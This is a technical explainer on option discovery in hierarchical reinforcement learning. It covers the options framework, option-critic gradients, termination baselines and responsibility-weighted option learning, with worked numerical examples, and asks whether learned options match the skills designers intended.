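# Do learned options match the intended skills? Option discovery and its constraints in hierarchical reinforcement learning

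## Options and intended skills

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent chooses among longer courses of behaviour, usually called options, such as walking to a door or picking up a cup, and a lower level of control works out the individual movements. An engineer can write options by hand, or an algorithm can construct them from the agent's experience. If an algorithm constructs them, nobody has said beforehand what each option is for, so they may not resemble any skill a person had in mind.

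### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes a state (a description of its situation) and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. The standard mathematical model of this interaction, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

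The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, while the same reward on the eleventh step adds about 0.35. A shorter route to the same reward therefore gives a higher return.

The state value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. This action value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most learning algorithms use this recursion to correct the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next.

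Some algorithms learn action values and then take the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change those parameters to increase the expected return. To compute it, the algorithm works out how a small change in the parameters would affect the probability of each action in each state, multiplies that effect by the action's value, and adds up the results, giving more weight to states the agent visits often. Actions with higher values become more likely, and the designer's intentions affect this calculation only through the reward.

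### What an option is

The framework that most later work uses comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option in their sense has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an option policy, which picks the actions while the option is running;
- a termination function, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

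An option for opening a door, for instance, may start only where there is a door. Its policy selects the actions for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination function ends the option when the door is open. An ordinary action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer behaviours. The definition does not require an option to have a purpose, so a random walk that stops with probability one tenth at every step is also a valid option.

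A high-level policy chooses among the options. In the usual arrangement, known as call-and-return, it picks one option, lets it run until that option's termination function ends it, and then picks again. The agent's behavior in a given state therefore depends on which option is running as well as on the state, so predicting the next movement requires knowing which option is active. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting it down, where the two options may call for different movements in the same state halfway through.

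Their main illustration is a small grid world that the field still uses. Walls divide the grid into four rooms connected by single-cell doorways (called hallways in the original). The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal cell and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

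Each room has two handwritten options, one for each doorway, for a total of eight. The option "go to the east doorway", for example, can start from any cell in the room or from the room's other doorway. Its option policy follows a shortest path to the east doorway while keeping the risk of entering the other doorway low. Its termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside, including the doorways. If the agent slips along the way, it can continue from its new cell because the option policy specifies an action for every cell in the room. A fixed list of moves could not adjust in this way. When the agent reaches the doorway, the option stops and the high-level policy chooses again.

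The doorway options made planning faster. Sutton and colleagues used value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps over the grid and recomputes each cell's value from the values of the cells reachable with one choice. With single actions, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had their initial value of zero after two sweeps. With the doorway options, and a goal that was itself a doorway, values spread to the rooms next to the goal in the first sweep and to the whole grid in the second.

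They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. No doorway option stops there, so planning with those options alone could never fully solve the task. Adding back the four single actions fixed this, and by the fourth sweep the values were close to correct across the grid. In a companion experiment, the agent had to learn by trial and error instead of planning. With only the doorway options, it still found the mid-room goal quickly in its first episodes, but in the long run it did worse than agents that had single actions, with or without the options. The doorway options worked as intended, but they didn't suit this task because an agent limited to them could at best run between doorways and sometimes reach the goal by chance along the way.

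### Options from a designer and options from data

People who could see the floor plan designed the eight doorway options. Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn such option policies itself if someone first specifies which cell each option should reach. They left open where these subgoals should come from.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, treats that gap as its central open problem. It defines option discovery as constructing the set of options, with an initiation set, option policy and termination function for each. Without discovery, a designer has to know in advance which skills a task needs and supply rules or training signals for each, which is easy for four rooms and much harder for a robot that sees through a camera. Klissarov and colleagues warn that if the hierarchy is poorly matched to the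 task, it can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. In their example, a ready-made door-opening skill fails on a stuck door, where the agent would need an unusual push and jiggle. Discovery could also let a long-lived agent keep adding options without an engineer's help, building new skills on old ones.

The number of possible option sets is enormous, and according to the overview, finding a good one can take more experience and computation than solving the task without hierarchy. Discovery is worthwhile mainly when the agent can use the options in many tasks or can start from existing data. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, had earlier made a similar criticism of methods that first search for subgoals and then train a policy for each. They proposed learning options from the task reward, with the designer specifying only the number of options.

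Researchers also disagree on what option discovery should aim for. Some methods look for bottlenecks such as doorways, some for behaviours that differ from one another as much as possible, and some for whatever raises the return. Klissarov and colleagues consider this variety one of the field's biggest obstacles because it makes methods hard to compare.

One can check the behaviour of a hand-written option against its name and specification. Discovered options typically have only an index, so calling one "good" can mean several things.

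### Three senses of a good option

An option can be useful for the task, meaning that an agent with it earns a higher return or reaches the same return with less experience or computation. Most of the benefits of hierarchy that Klissarov and colleagues list are of this kind. An agent that commits to one behaviour for many steps explores further than one that chooses a new action at every step. When a reward arrives late, the agent can trace it back over a few options instead of hundreds of single actions. It can also reuse options in new tasks and plan far ahead in few steps.

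An option can also correspond to an intended skill, meaning a behaviour that a designer specified, or would recognise, as the option's purpose. Whether it does depends on its initiation set, policy and termination condition. An option that heads for the east doorway but usually terminates halfway does not match the skill "go to the east doorway", even if each of its moves is sensible.

An option is understandable if a person who watches it or reads a description of it can say what it will do and roughly when it will stop.

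An example in the four-rooms grid shows that none of these implies the others. Suppose the goal is in the middle of the room where the agent starts, and the designer asked for options that go to doorways.

Option A, which the agent learned, takes it from most parts of the room to one of four scattered cells, and from each of those another learned option quickly reaches the goal. This raises the return, but A has nothing to do with doorways, and the places where the agent stops look arbitrary to an observer. Option B is the hand-written skill "go to the east doorway". It meets its specification exactly but takes the agent away from the goal. An operator who has only a log with the entry "option 5" and a dozen slippery moves, some of them leading away from the nearer doorway, could not tell what B is for. Option C makes the agent walk to the nearest wall and push against it until a time limit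 runs out. This behavior is easy to recognize, but it isn't an intended skill and it earns no reward.

Small changes to the setting alter these verdicts even when the options stay the same. B becomes useful if the goal moves to the east doorway, and it becomes understandable if the operator is given the design document. An option's usefulness depends on the task and the other available options, and whether someone can understand it depends on who they are and what information they have. A rising return is evidence that options are useful, but it provides very little evidence about their other properties.

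### Predicting and correcting an agent

An agent full of options like A would be fine if only return mattered. The other two senses matter when a person has to predict what the agent will do or intervene to change it.

Klissarov and colleagues use the example of a robot finding its way through a building to argue that hierarchy can make behaviour easier to interpret. The forces at the robot's joints mean little to an observer, but people can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs", then "descend to the first floor", and object to a step before the robot takes it. They expect this to matter more as agents move into settings where mistakes are costly, and they suggest that hierarchy could serve as an interface for alignment (keeping an agent's behaviour in line with what people want). They caution that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour, and only those that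 do offer this benefit.

The stairs example assumes that the option labeled "reach the stairs" does that in new buildings as well as in the ones where it was trained. If it heads for any dark opening in an unfamiliar building, the label gives the operator false confidence, which is arguably worse than having no label. Correction also requires that the option not combine separate skills. If one option both reaches the stairs and steers around people, an operator who forbids it because the stairs are wet also turns off the steering.

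This kind of mixing is apparently common. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes options that agents learn autonomously as often entangled or overlapping in their goals. It adds that knowing which skill is active does not tell an observer why the high-level policy selected it, a problem that remains even when the options are clean and well named. Labels can also leave out too much. Luo's lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, say that more abstract representations are "sometimes" easier for people to understand because there is less to take in, but warn against over-abstraction.

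This is unsurprising because, as Saulières (2025) points out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, researchers originally developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalisation, not to explain policies. Of the 20 hierarchical works in the survey, 12 focus on interpretability. The share in the whole field is presumably lower, since Saulières picked works for their relevance to explanation. Several of the 12 are readable because they tie parts of the hierarchy to symbolic labels or descriptions in ordinary language, so much of the meaning comes from people. Similarly, in the summary table of their overview, Klissarov and colleagues rate fifteen families of discovery methods on credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but not on interpretability.

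The same overview gives a more favorable account of options that an agent learns from the task reward alone, and says that their interpretability "naturally emerges". Part of its evidence is a four-rooms experiment in which the options that Bacon and colleagues trained tended to stop near doorways, though nobody had told the agent that doorways were special. The result is striking, but it concerns where the options end, and two options that stop at the same doorway can do quite different things on the way there.

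## How the task reward trains options without naming skills

Bacon and colleagues extended the policy gradient to options so that an agent can learn them from the task reward. They named the method option-critic after actor-critic learning, in which an actor picks actions and a critic estimates the return they lead to. In option-critic, the actor consists of the high-level policy, the option policies and the termination functions. The critic estimates the expected return with each option running.

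### The value of a running option

Training aims to maximise the expected return from a given starting state and option. Three equations express how a single option affects that return. In them, πₒ(a | s) is the probability that option o picks action a in state s, and βₒ(s) is the probability that it stops on arriving in s.

The value of running option o from state s is an average over the actions its policy might pick:

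Q(s, o) = Σₐ πₒ(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

The value of taking action a while o is running is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the states that might come next:

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(o, s′)

The third equation gives U, the value of arriving in s′ with o still running. The option either continues or stops, and if it stops the agent chooses again:

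U(o, s′) = (1 − βₒ(s′)) Q(s′, o) + βₒ(s′) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of choosing an option again in s′. Suppose continuing is worth 0.6, choosing again is worth 0.8, and the option stops with probability 0.25. Arriving in s′ is then worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65.

An option's value includes V(s′), which covers all rewards from when the option stops to the end of the episode, even those the agent collects with other options. An option that walks to a doorway therefore gets credit for whatever the agent earns later, but none for reaching the doorway itself.

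### The two gradients

For the option policies, the gradient of the expected return is

Σ μ(s, o) Σₐ [∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

where the outer sum runs over all states and options. θ stands for the parameters of the option policies, and μ(s, o) measures how often the agent is in state s with option o running, with later visits counting for less. This is the ordinary policy gradient with pairs of states and options in place of states. Within each option, actions that lead to more return become more likely. An option learns only from the steps on which it runs, although some methods, such as the one in *Flexible Option Learning*, also update options that were not running.

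Bacon and colleagues contrast the option-policy gradient with methods that train each option on its own subgoal and ignore how a change to the option affects the rest of the task. Suppose a robot has to open a door and then press a switch with its right hand. Using either hand meets the subgoal "door open" equally well, but the option-policy gradient pushes the option towards using the left hand, because that saves time later.

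The termination gradient follows from the third value equation. In the numerical example, raising the probability of stopping from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the value of arriving from 0.65 to 0.67. The gain of 0.02 is the change in probability (0.1) times the amount by which choosing afresh beats continuing (0.2). Adding up such effects over all states and options gives

−Σ μ(s′, o) [∂βₒ(s′)/∂ϑ] A(s′, o)

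where ϑ stands for the parameters of the termination functions and μ now counts arrivals in s′ with o running. A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the option advantage, the value of continuing minus the value of choosing afresh. If it is negative, stopping becomes more likely; if it is positive, stopping becomes less likely. The formula contains no term for whether the option has finished anything. A hand halfway around a doorknob is a good place to stop if another option has a higher value from there.

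Both theorems assume that every option can start in every state, so option-critic learns each option's policy and termination function but not where the option can start. Bacon and colleagues call this assumption perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The theorems also assume that each component has its own parameters. According to *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, this second assumption holds when the algorithm stores its values in a table but never in practice with deep networks. For example, in the network that Bacon and colleagues used for Atari games, all the option policies and termination functions take their input from the same layer of 512 units, so training one option can alter the others.

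### One pass of the algorithm

The simplest version keeps a table of values. At the start of an episode, the agent usually picks the option with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random in order to explore. It then repeats the following steps until the episode ends:

1. The running option o picks an action a in state s. The agent takes it and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
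2. The critic computes a target for Q(s, o, a). The target is r plus γ times the value of arriving in s′, taking the value of the best option there as the value of choosing afresh. The critic then moves its stored value part of the way to the target. With the numbers above, no reward and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.65, or about 0.64. A stored value of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 give a new value of about 0.57. If the episode ends in s′, the target is just r.
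3. The algorithm changes the policy of option o so that action a becomes more likely in s if its value is positive, and less likely if its value is negative. The size of the change grows with the size of the value.
4. The algorithm changes the probability that o stops in s′, using the option advantage. In the example the advantage is −0.2, so stopping becomes more likely.
5. A random draw with probability βₒ(s′) determines whether o stops. If it does, the agent picks an option again in the same way as at the start. Otherwise o continues from s′.

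The critic learns faster than the options do, so its estimates can keep up as the options change. The high-level policy needs no gradient in this version because it chooses options based on their values, but Bacon and colleagues allow other ways of training it.

### What the designer supplies

The designer sets the number of options, along with the learning rates and network sizes that any reinforcement learning method needs. Bacon and colleagues state that option-critic doesn't need subgoals, extra rewards, demonstrations or a set of related tasks. The overview by Klissarov and colleagues fits option-critic into a general template for discovery methods, in which one step specifies what each option should achieve. For option-critic, that step contains only the task reward, which all the options share.

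*Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) extended both theorems to hierarchies of any depth, in which higher options choose among lower ones. It again used no subgoals or additional rewards.

Even the number of options is hard to choose. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, regard having to set it by hand as a fundamental problem. They gave simulated robots two options each, and how the robots used them depended on the task. On a course with slippery blocks of ice, a hopping robot used one option on open ground and both to get past a block. In the standard movement tasks, the robots used one option only to gain speed at the start of an episode.

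A designer who wanted "hop" and "cross the ice" would have specified only the number of options, two, and so would a designer who wanted "left turn" and "right turn".

### Sixteen ways to divide four states

A small example shows why the task reward cannot favour the designer's division of the task. A robot has to reach for a cup, grasp it, carry it to a table and let go. Each of these four stages is a state with one correct action, and any other action ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for letting go of the cup at the table. The robot has two options, A and B, and can switch between them at every step without penalty. The designer wants one option to pick up the cup (states 1 and 2) and the other to carry it to the table and let go (states 3 and 4).

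Each state can belong to A or to B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the states to the options. As long as the option in charge of each state takes the correct action there, the robot makes the same four movements under every assignment. The reward arrives on the fourth step, so with γ = 0.9 the return is always 0.9³ = 0.729. Five of the sixteen look like this:

| Option in charge of states 1–4 | Division of work | Return |
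|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | A picks up the cup and B puts it down, as intended | 0.729 |
| B, B, A, A | The intended split with the labels swapped | 0.729 |
| A, B, A, B | A reaches and carries; B grasps and lets go | 0.729 |
| A, B, B, B | A only reaches; B does the rest | 0.729 |
| A, A, A, A | A does everything and B never runs | 0.729 |

Only the first two assignments match the designer's split, and they differ just in their labels. An agent that has learned to alternate between A and B would not increase its return by switching to the intended split. The assignment it learns depends on factors such as its initial weights and the order of its early successes.

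The number of ways to assign states to options grows exponentially with the number of states. The four-rooms grid has 103 cells besides the goal (Liu and Jing, 2026, *When Do Options Help?*), and there are about 10³¹ ways to divide them between two options.

The return also does not depend on what an option would do in states where it never runs. If each state offers two actions, the option that doesn't run in a given state can have either action as its policy there, so each of the 16 assignments has 16 versions with identical returns. In most versions of the intended split, A takes a wrong action in state 3 or 4, which would surprise an operator who started it there.

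In one version of every assignment, the idle option would also take the correct action in every state, so A and B are both complete copies of the optimal policy. This solution also earns the maximum return, but it makes the choice between options meaningless. The problem also arises in practice. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, name options with very similar behaviour as one of the two main problems with option-critic.

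The options in the example have no limits, but real ones do. Suppose the correct action is "left" in states 1 and 2 and "right" in states 3 and 4, and each option must take the same action in every state. Then only the two intended assignments earn the full return. Neural networks have milder limits of this kind because they tend to give similar states similar actions, which may be why learned options sometimes look sensible. But here the restriction on the options determines the split, and the reward only rules out splits that violate it. The result matches the designer's skills only if those skills happen to fit the restriction. Two options with one action each could not complete the cup task, which needs four different actions.

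### Two baselines for stopping

The termination functions could in principle still end options at sensible points. Their training compares the value of the running option with V(s), the value of choosing an option again. Researchers have computed this baseline in two ways.

*Safe Option-Critic* (2018) defines the baseline V(s) as the average value of the options, weighted by the high-level policy's probability of choosing each one. The original proof of the termination gradient uses the same average. Liu and Jing instead use the value of the best option in their version of the original table-based method. Bacon and colleagues describe V(s) both as an expected value over options and as reflecting the optimal option, so their wording fits either definition.

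The choice matters. Suppose that in some state one option is worth 1.0 and the other 0.8, and the high-level policy picks the better one 95% of the time. The average value is then 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

| Running option | Value | Advantage over the average | Advantage over the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.0 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Worse | 0.8 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

The better option has a positive advantage over the average, so training makes it less likely to stop. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies option-critic to networks made of specialised sub-networks, explains that the gradient makes an option last longer if it is worth more than the expected value of a new choice.

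When advantage is measured against the maximum option value, the best option scores zero and every other option scores below zero. Liu and Jing point out that the update can then only raise the probability of stopping. Value estimates are noisy early in training, so the best option may temporarily look slightly worse than another. Each time that happens while the option is running, its probability of stopping rises, and no later update lowers it. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) attribute the tendency of options to shrink to single steps partly to this kind of noise.

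This training approaches a rule under which an option stops unless continuing is worth strictly more than choosing again. Liu and Jing also prove that, under this rule, every option stops after every step if the baseline is the maximum and the high-level policy uses the same value estimates, because continuing is then never worth strictly more.

The average baseline offers less protection than it seems to, because the push to prolong the better option weakens as the high-level policy chooses that option more often. In the table, the policy chooses it nearly all the time, so the push is only 0.01. If the policy always chose the best option, the average would equal the maximum and the push would disappear.

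Bacon and colleagues noticed in their experiments that options tended to get shorter during training. They considered this unsurprising, since single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. To counter this in the Atari games, they added 0.01 to every option advantage. In the example above, this changes the values in the last column to +0.01 and −0.19, the same as with the average. Later work developed this margin into a deliberation cost, a penalty for switching options.

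Neither baseline makes an option stop when its intended skill is complete. In the cup task, suppose A picks up the cup, and both A and B select the correct actions for putting it down. Both options then have an advantage of zero in state 3 under either baseline. The termination gradient is zero there, so A may continue past the point where the designer wanted it to stop.

### The original experiments

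Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in the four-rooms grid. The goal was in the east doorway, and each episode started in a random cell elsewhere. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random empty neighbouring cell. The discount factor was 0.99. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room and measured how quickly the agents adapted.

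Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options, a standard actor-critic method and one that learns action values. It had learned the first task about as fast as they had. This is evidence that the options were useful, at least for adapting to a new goal in a familiar building, but it doesn't show what about them helped.

The second test was Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of irregular obstacles. The agent lost 5 points for each push on the ball and 1 for each step without a push, and earned 10,000 for reaching the target. Agents with two, three or four options all learned a nearly optimal set within 40 episodes. When the agent had four options, it used all four in successful runs, and one option regularly took over near the target. The options had divided the task in a recognisable way, although Bacon and colleagues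 had not specified a "finish the maze" skill, and a different maze might have produced a different division.

Bacon and colleagues then tried four Atari video games with eight options per game. The network received screen images and learned its own description of them along with the options. In three of the games, Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, option-critic scored higher than the original DQN, a 2013 agent that chose single actions. Besides a set number of options, these runs needed the 0.01 margin, a penalty to stop the option policies from settling on one action too early, and a less noisy gradient, which the researchers got by subtracting the option's value from the action's value. None of these additions specified what any option should do.

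The clearest example of interpretable options came from Seaquest. When the agent had only two options, one specialised in action sequences that included the up button and the other in sequences that included the down button. An earlier method that divides a game into regions had found similar options, which suggests that the split reflects something in the game rather than a quirk of one algorithm. However, this is only one game with two options, and a split between up and down is easy for people to name. Bacon and colleagues give no comparable account of the eight-option agents.

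### What the doorway terminations show

The finding that learned options tend to stop near doorways is based on maps of each option's probability of stopping in every cell. The maps are for an agent with four options, and Bacon and colleagues report the same pattern with eight.

The maps do not show which way an option moves. An option that tends to stop near every doorway, whichever way it was heading, does not have the skill "go to the east doorway". Testing a learned option for that skill would require starting it from many cells and recording where it ends up.

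The maps could also partly reflect how often the agent visited each cell. At the start of training, every option had a 50% chance of stopping in every cell. If the updates used the maximum as their baseline, they could only raise that probability, and cells that the agent visited more often would receive more updates. Any route between rooms has to pass through a doorway, and Harutyunyan and colleagues note that successful routes visit such bottlenecks more often than other places. This explanation is a conjecture, and the size of each update also depends on how much the options differ in value. Comparing the maps with visit counts would help to test it, but the original paper contains no such comparison.

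Training on the task reward also does not reliably produce terminations at doorways. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a later version of option-critic, with a deliberation cost, on the same floor plan. Their agent saw the grid as an image, and its goal switched among eight locations every 20 episodes. Its options tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. Because the set-ups differ, this result does not contradict the original maps.

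Options that stop near doorways may still be unable to reach them. Using the original settings in the same grid, Liu and Jing found that in many cells, options had locked onto actions that no optimal policy would take, a failure they call policy necrosis. An option can therefore have a high probability of stopping at a doorway but still push against a wall when it starts across the room.

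## How experience is divided among options

Each step can train one or more option policies, and the learning rule determines which. Option-critic trains only the option that was running. Other methods estimate how likely each option is to have produced the action, and train every option in proportion to that probability. Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, call an update to the running option alone "on-option" and an update to all options "off-option". The rule affects how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience, and can also affect which behaviour each option learns.

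### Training only the option that ran

Suppose a new agent has two options, A and B, with random initial policies of about equal quality. It happens to pick A first and reaches the goal. The update makes A's successful actions more likely and raises A's estimated value, so the high-level policy is now more likely to choose A. If the agent picks the option with the highest value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, it will pick B only about 50 times in the next 1,000 choices. It will pick A the other 950 times, and A will keep improving. If the agent had picked B first, B might have received most of the experience instead.

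In *Flexible Option Learning*, Klissarov and Precup call this a "rich-get-richer" effect and consider it a likely reason that some agents rely on a single option. Even when both options stay in use, chance influences what each one learns. Whichever option happens to be running when the agent first gets through a doorway learns from that success, and the agent then becomes more likely to pick it near doorways.

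On-option learning also wastes data. If A takes a step that B would probably have taken too, the outcome is informative about B, but only A is updated. Sutton and colleagues had already addressed this for fixed options by updating the values of all options consistent with the action. The problem is harder when the option policies are changing.

### Inferring which option was responsible

The alternative is to treat the option as a hidden variable, as if nobody had recorded which one was running. Let p(o) be the probability that option o is running in state s, before the action is known. Once the agent takes action a, Bayes' rule gives the responsibility of option o:

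w(o) = p(o) πₒ(a | s) / Σₒ′ p(o′) πₒ′(a | s)

The same quantity appears in the policy gradient. The probability that the agent as a whole takes action a is π(a | s) = Σₒ p(o) πₒ(a | s). A policy-gradient method changes the logarithm of this probability in proportion to the return. If p(o) stays fixed, the derivative is

∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = Σₒ p(o) [∂πₒ(a | s)/∂θ] / π(a | s) = Σₒ w(o) ∂ log πₒ(a | s)/∂θ

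Each option therefore receives its ordinary policy-gradient update multiplied by its responsibility.

Suppose two options have equal priors, p(A) = p(B) = 0.5, and that A would take the observed action with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The responsibilities are then 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for A and 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for B.

Over several steps, the responsibilities from one step determine the priors for the next. If h(o | s′) is the probability that the high-level policy picks o in the next state s′, then

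next prior of o = w(o) (1 − βₒ(s′)) + h(o | s′) Σₒ′ w(o′) βₒ′(s′)

The first term covers the case where o was running and continues. The second covers the case where some option stops and the agent picks o. The probability of landing in s′ does not appear because, given the state and the action, it is the same whichever option was running.

Suppose the agent takes three steps like the one above, and the options never stop. The probability of the three actions is 0.6³ = 0.216 under A and 0.4³ = 0.064 under B, so A's responsibility is 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064) = 0.77. If each option instead stops half the time and the high-level policy picks between them evenly, A's responsibility after three steps is 0.67. If both stop after every step, it stays at 0.60, because earlier actions carry no information about the current option.

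A's responsibility also depends on when the algorithm calculates it. If the algorithm uses only the actions up to and including each step, A's responsibility is 0.60 for the first step, 0.69 for the second and 0.77 for the third. If it waits until the sequence is finished and uses all the actions, A's responsibility is 0.77 for every step, because a single option must have produced all three.

Responsibility can differ from which option actually ran. In the one-step example, A receives 0.6 of the update even if B was running. Over many such steps, A will have been running about 60% of the times that this action occurred. The two rules therefore make the same change on average for a single step, provided that later rewards do not depend on which option ran, but inference makes each update depend less on which option happened to be running.

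Dividing experience by responsibility does less for an option that the agent has neglected. Suppose the high-level policy picks option A 95% of the time and option B otherwise, and B would now take the observed action with probability 0.6, against 0.4 for A. B fits the action better, but its responsibility is only 0.03/0.41, or about 0.07, because its prior is so low. Options that are already picked often can therefore keep receiving most of the experience.

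### How small differences grow

Responsibilities can also amplify an accidental difference between options. For example, an agent's successful experience might consist of three-step segments in which it moves left or right, either fast or slowly, without switching options. The four combinations of direction and speed are equally common and earn the same reward. Each option has one probability of moving left and another of moving fast, and the agent picks its options equally often.

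Option A starts with a 0.51 probability of moving left and option B with 0.49. Both move fast half the time. The algorithm computes each option's responsibility for every segment, refits both options to the segments weighted by those responsibilities, and repeats. This is expectation maximisation, and *Probabilistic Inference for Determining Options in Reinforcement Learning* (Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues, 2016) used a version of it to learn options. The middle column below follows A from this start. The last column uses the larger initial difference from the earlier example, 0.6 against 0.4.

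| Rounds of refitting | A's probability of moving left, from 0.51 | A's probability of moving left, from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | over 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

B's probability is always one minus A's, so A becomes the "left" option and B the "right" option. Both still move fast half the time. If the initial difference of 0.02 had been in speed instead of direction, the same arithmetic would have produced fast and slow options. The two divisions fit the experience equally well. A designer who wanted fast and slow options would get left and right ones because of a tiny difference in the initial weights.

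Gradient methods change the options more gradually, but similar feedback can occur. An option that is more likely to take an action gets more of the credit for it, which can make the option even more likely to take that action. But if the same action is best in a state for two options, both move towards it and may end up as copies of each other instead of separating.

### Inference inside the policy gradient

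Daniel and colleagues assumed that the option policies had a linear structure. *An Inference-Based Policy Gradient Method for Learning Options* (Smith, van Hoof and Pineau, 2018) dropped that assumption. Its method, the Inferred Option Policy Gradient (IOPG), sums over the options that might have been running along a trajectory and differentiates through the whole calculation. The gradient therefore accounts for how a change to a termination function, for example, alters the priors at later steps.

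IOPG infers which option was running and needs no record of it, so it can also learn from behaviour that a different policy generated. Smith and colleagues report that it needed less experience than the leading end-to-end methods of the time. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) uses IOPG for this reason in its method for learning options that can be reused across tasks.

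Later comparisons are less favourable to IOPG. Klissarov and Precup included it in their tests on simulated robots and found that its updates to all options gave no practical advantage. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of combining its inference with newer policy-optimisation methods. Zhang and Whiteson also note that in IOAC, the actor-critic version of the method, the gradient becomes more biased as trajectories get longer.

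Smith and colleagues also claim that the inference procedure yields options that can be "easily interpreted", and that their experiments confirm this. There is no mathematical reason to expect this in general. Responsibilities are higher for options that make the observed actions likely, and a set of options can make those actions likely while dividing the task in a way that no person would recognise. In the example above, the options are easy to interpret because the experience consisted of segments that people already have words for. The later comparisons with IOPG on simulated robots measured return, so they do not test the claim.

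### Hindsight options and the limit on switches

Robots make data efficiency especially important because their experience is slow and expensive to collect. Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, developed an algorithm for this setting called Hindsight Off-policy Options, or HO2. It keeps old trajectories and trains on them repeatedly, although earlier versions of the policy produced them. One update goes as follows:

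1. The algorithm works along a stored trajectory and computes the probability of each option at each step, using a recursion like the one above.
2. It updates a critic that estimates the value of each combination of state, option and action.
3. In each stored state, it draws options and actions from the current policy and weights them by the exponential of their estimated value, so that better ones count for more.
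4. It changes the policy to make the heavily weighted samples more likely, while a constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The full recursion uses the recorded actions as evidence about which option was running. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that leaving this evidence out improved performance in most of their experiments, so in practice HO2 computes the option probabilities from the visited states alone. In the three-step example, A and B would both stay at 0.5. A likely explanation is that the recorded actions are out of date, since an action that A often took a thousand updates ago is weak evidence about A now. The effect was smaller when the data came from the current policy. In HO2, then, how much an option learns from a sample depends on the critic's estimates. Unlike under the responsibility rule, the option gets no extra credit for being likely to have produced the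 recorded action.

HO2 can also impose a hard limit on the number of switches. The recursion then keeps a separate probability for each combination of current option and number of switches so far, and adds up only those within the limit. With two options and three steps, for instance, a limit of one switch excludes two of the eight possible sequences, A-B-A and B-A-B. A hard limit avoids a penalty term, whose size the designer would have to balance against the task reward.

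Wulfmeier and colleagues set the limit to five switches on standard simulated control tasks, which made little difference to performance. The limit helped considerably in a transfer experiment with a simulated robot arm. They first trained options on all but the hardest task in a set, either stacking blocks or catching a ball in a cup, and then trained the agent on the hardest task using those options. Options that switched less often led to better performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that fewer switches give the high-level policy less to search through. An agent that starts from scratch also has to learn consistent options while solving the task, which probably cancels the benefit.

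HO2 outperformed IOPG, option-critic and DAC on the standard control tasks. But an agent without options that trained on stored data in a similar way could also beat those three methods, so much of HO2's lead probably comes from reusing data. The robot-arm tasks offer a better comparison. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared HO2 with a single policy and with a mixture of sub-policies that could change at every step, training all three from camera images and with shared data. HO2 did best, and its advantage was largest on the difficult stacking tasks.

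In one set of experiments, a rolling ball or one of two four-legged robots had to reach one of three targets in a room. How the options divided the work depended on the body, the task and the algorithm's settings. The ball's options corresponded to turning left or right with different amounts of forward force. The legged robots switched options more often, which suggests that their options were short leg movements.

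Giving only the high-level policy information about which target was chosen made the agents use a wider range of options. It also made the options' actions more distinct, though they still overlapped heavily. On a clustering score from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer separation, the best average for actions was 0.029. Wulfmeier and colleagues use these scores only to compare settings, because several options can represent the same skill. An option's index in HO2 therefore doesn't reliably identify its skill.

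### Weighting options by their chance of selection

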